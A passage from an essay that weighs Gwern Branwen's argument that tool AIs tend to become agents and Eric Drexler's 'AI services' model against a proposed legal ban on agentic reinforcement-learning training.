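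Even a modest loss of capability could matter under competition. The best-known argument for this is in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), and part of it concerns speed and cost. A person who has to approve each action slows the work, so a trading firm whose program waits for approval will lose to one whose program trades by itself.

Branwen also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think and when to look something up. For example, suppose a machine works up to a certain setting, out of 1,024, and fails at every higher one. An experimenter who chooses each test can find the limit in about ten tests by starting in the middle and discarding half the remaining settings each time. An experimenter who receives results for random settings needs about 1,500 tests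 on average, because the highest working setting and the lowest failing one must both come up.

Bengio and colleagues answer a similar objection in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They say the scaffold or a person can make these choices, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. If a learned component selects searches or experiments, it must be judged by whether it improves predictions, not by its effect on the world. Their answer works for the machine with 1,024 settings, since a few lines of code can always pick the middle one. It is less convincing for a chemist with forty puzzling results and no obvious next step. In that case, Branwen's argument implies that a system trained on the outcomes of its own choices will beat one that follows written rules, but Bengio and colleagues want to exclude that kind of training.

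In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI does not have to be a general agent. He described a world of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate a contract, another design a bridge, and a third test the design. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including the research that produces better services. A customer who orders a bridge has no use for a system with plans that extend beyond it. Drexler also separated learning from use, since a developer can train a system extensively and then sell a version that performs one task and stops.

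Drexler's case partly depends on whether separate services work as well as one general system, and the industry's experience since then has been mixed. DeepSeek's decision to merge its specialists into a single model suggests that it saw an advantage in combining them. But most agents still receive a particular job from a customer and stop when they finish it. The work of OpenAI's models that can run for weeks is harder to describe as a limited task.

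Drexler's argument is a much stronger case for limiting how long and how broadly a system may act than for banning agentic RL. A program that repairs one fault and then shuts down is a service in his sense, even if its developer trained it on episodes of 300 actions. The length clause would make that training illegal.

Branwen's argument has a different weakness when applied to the ban, because it describes a market where customers are free to choose agents. If every competitor has to use permitted systems, none of them loses business by doing so. A company that obeyed the law could match the small trained model's performance on AppWorld by running a model with about four and a half times as many weights and no agentic training, and its domestic rivals would face the same extra cost. A foreign competitor not bound by the law would avoid that cost, and it could also give the larger model agentic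 training.
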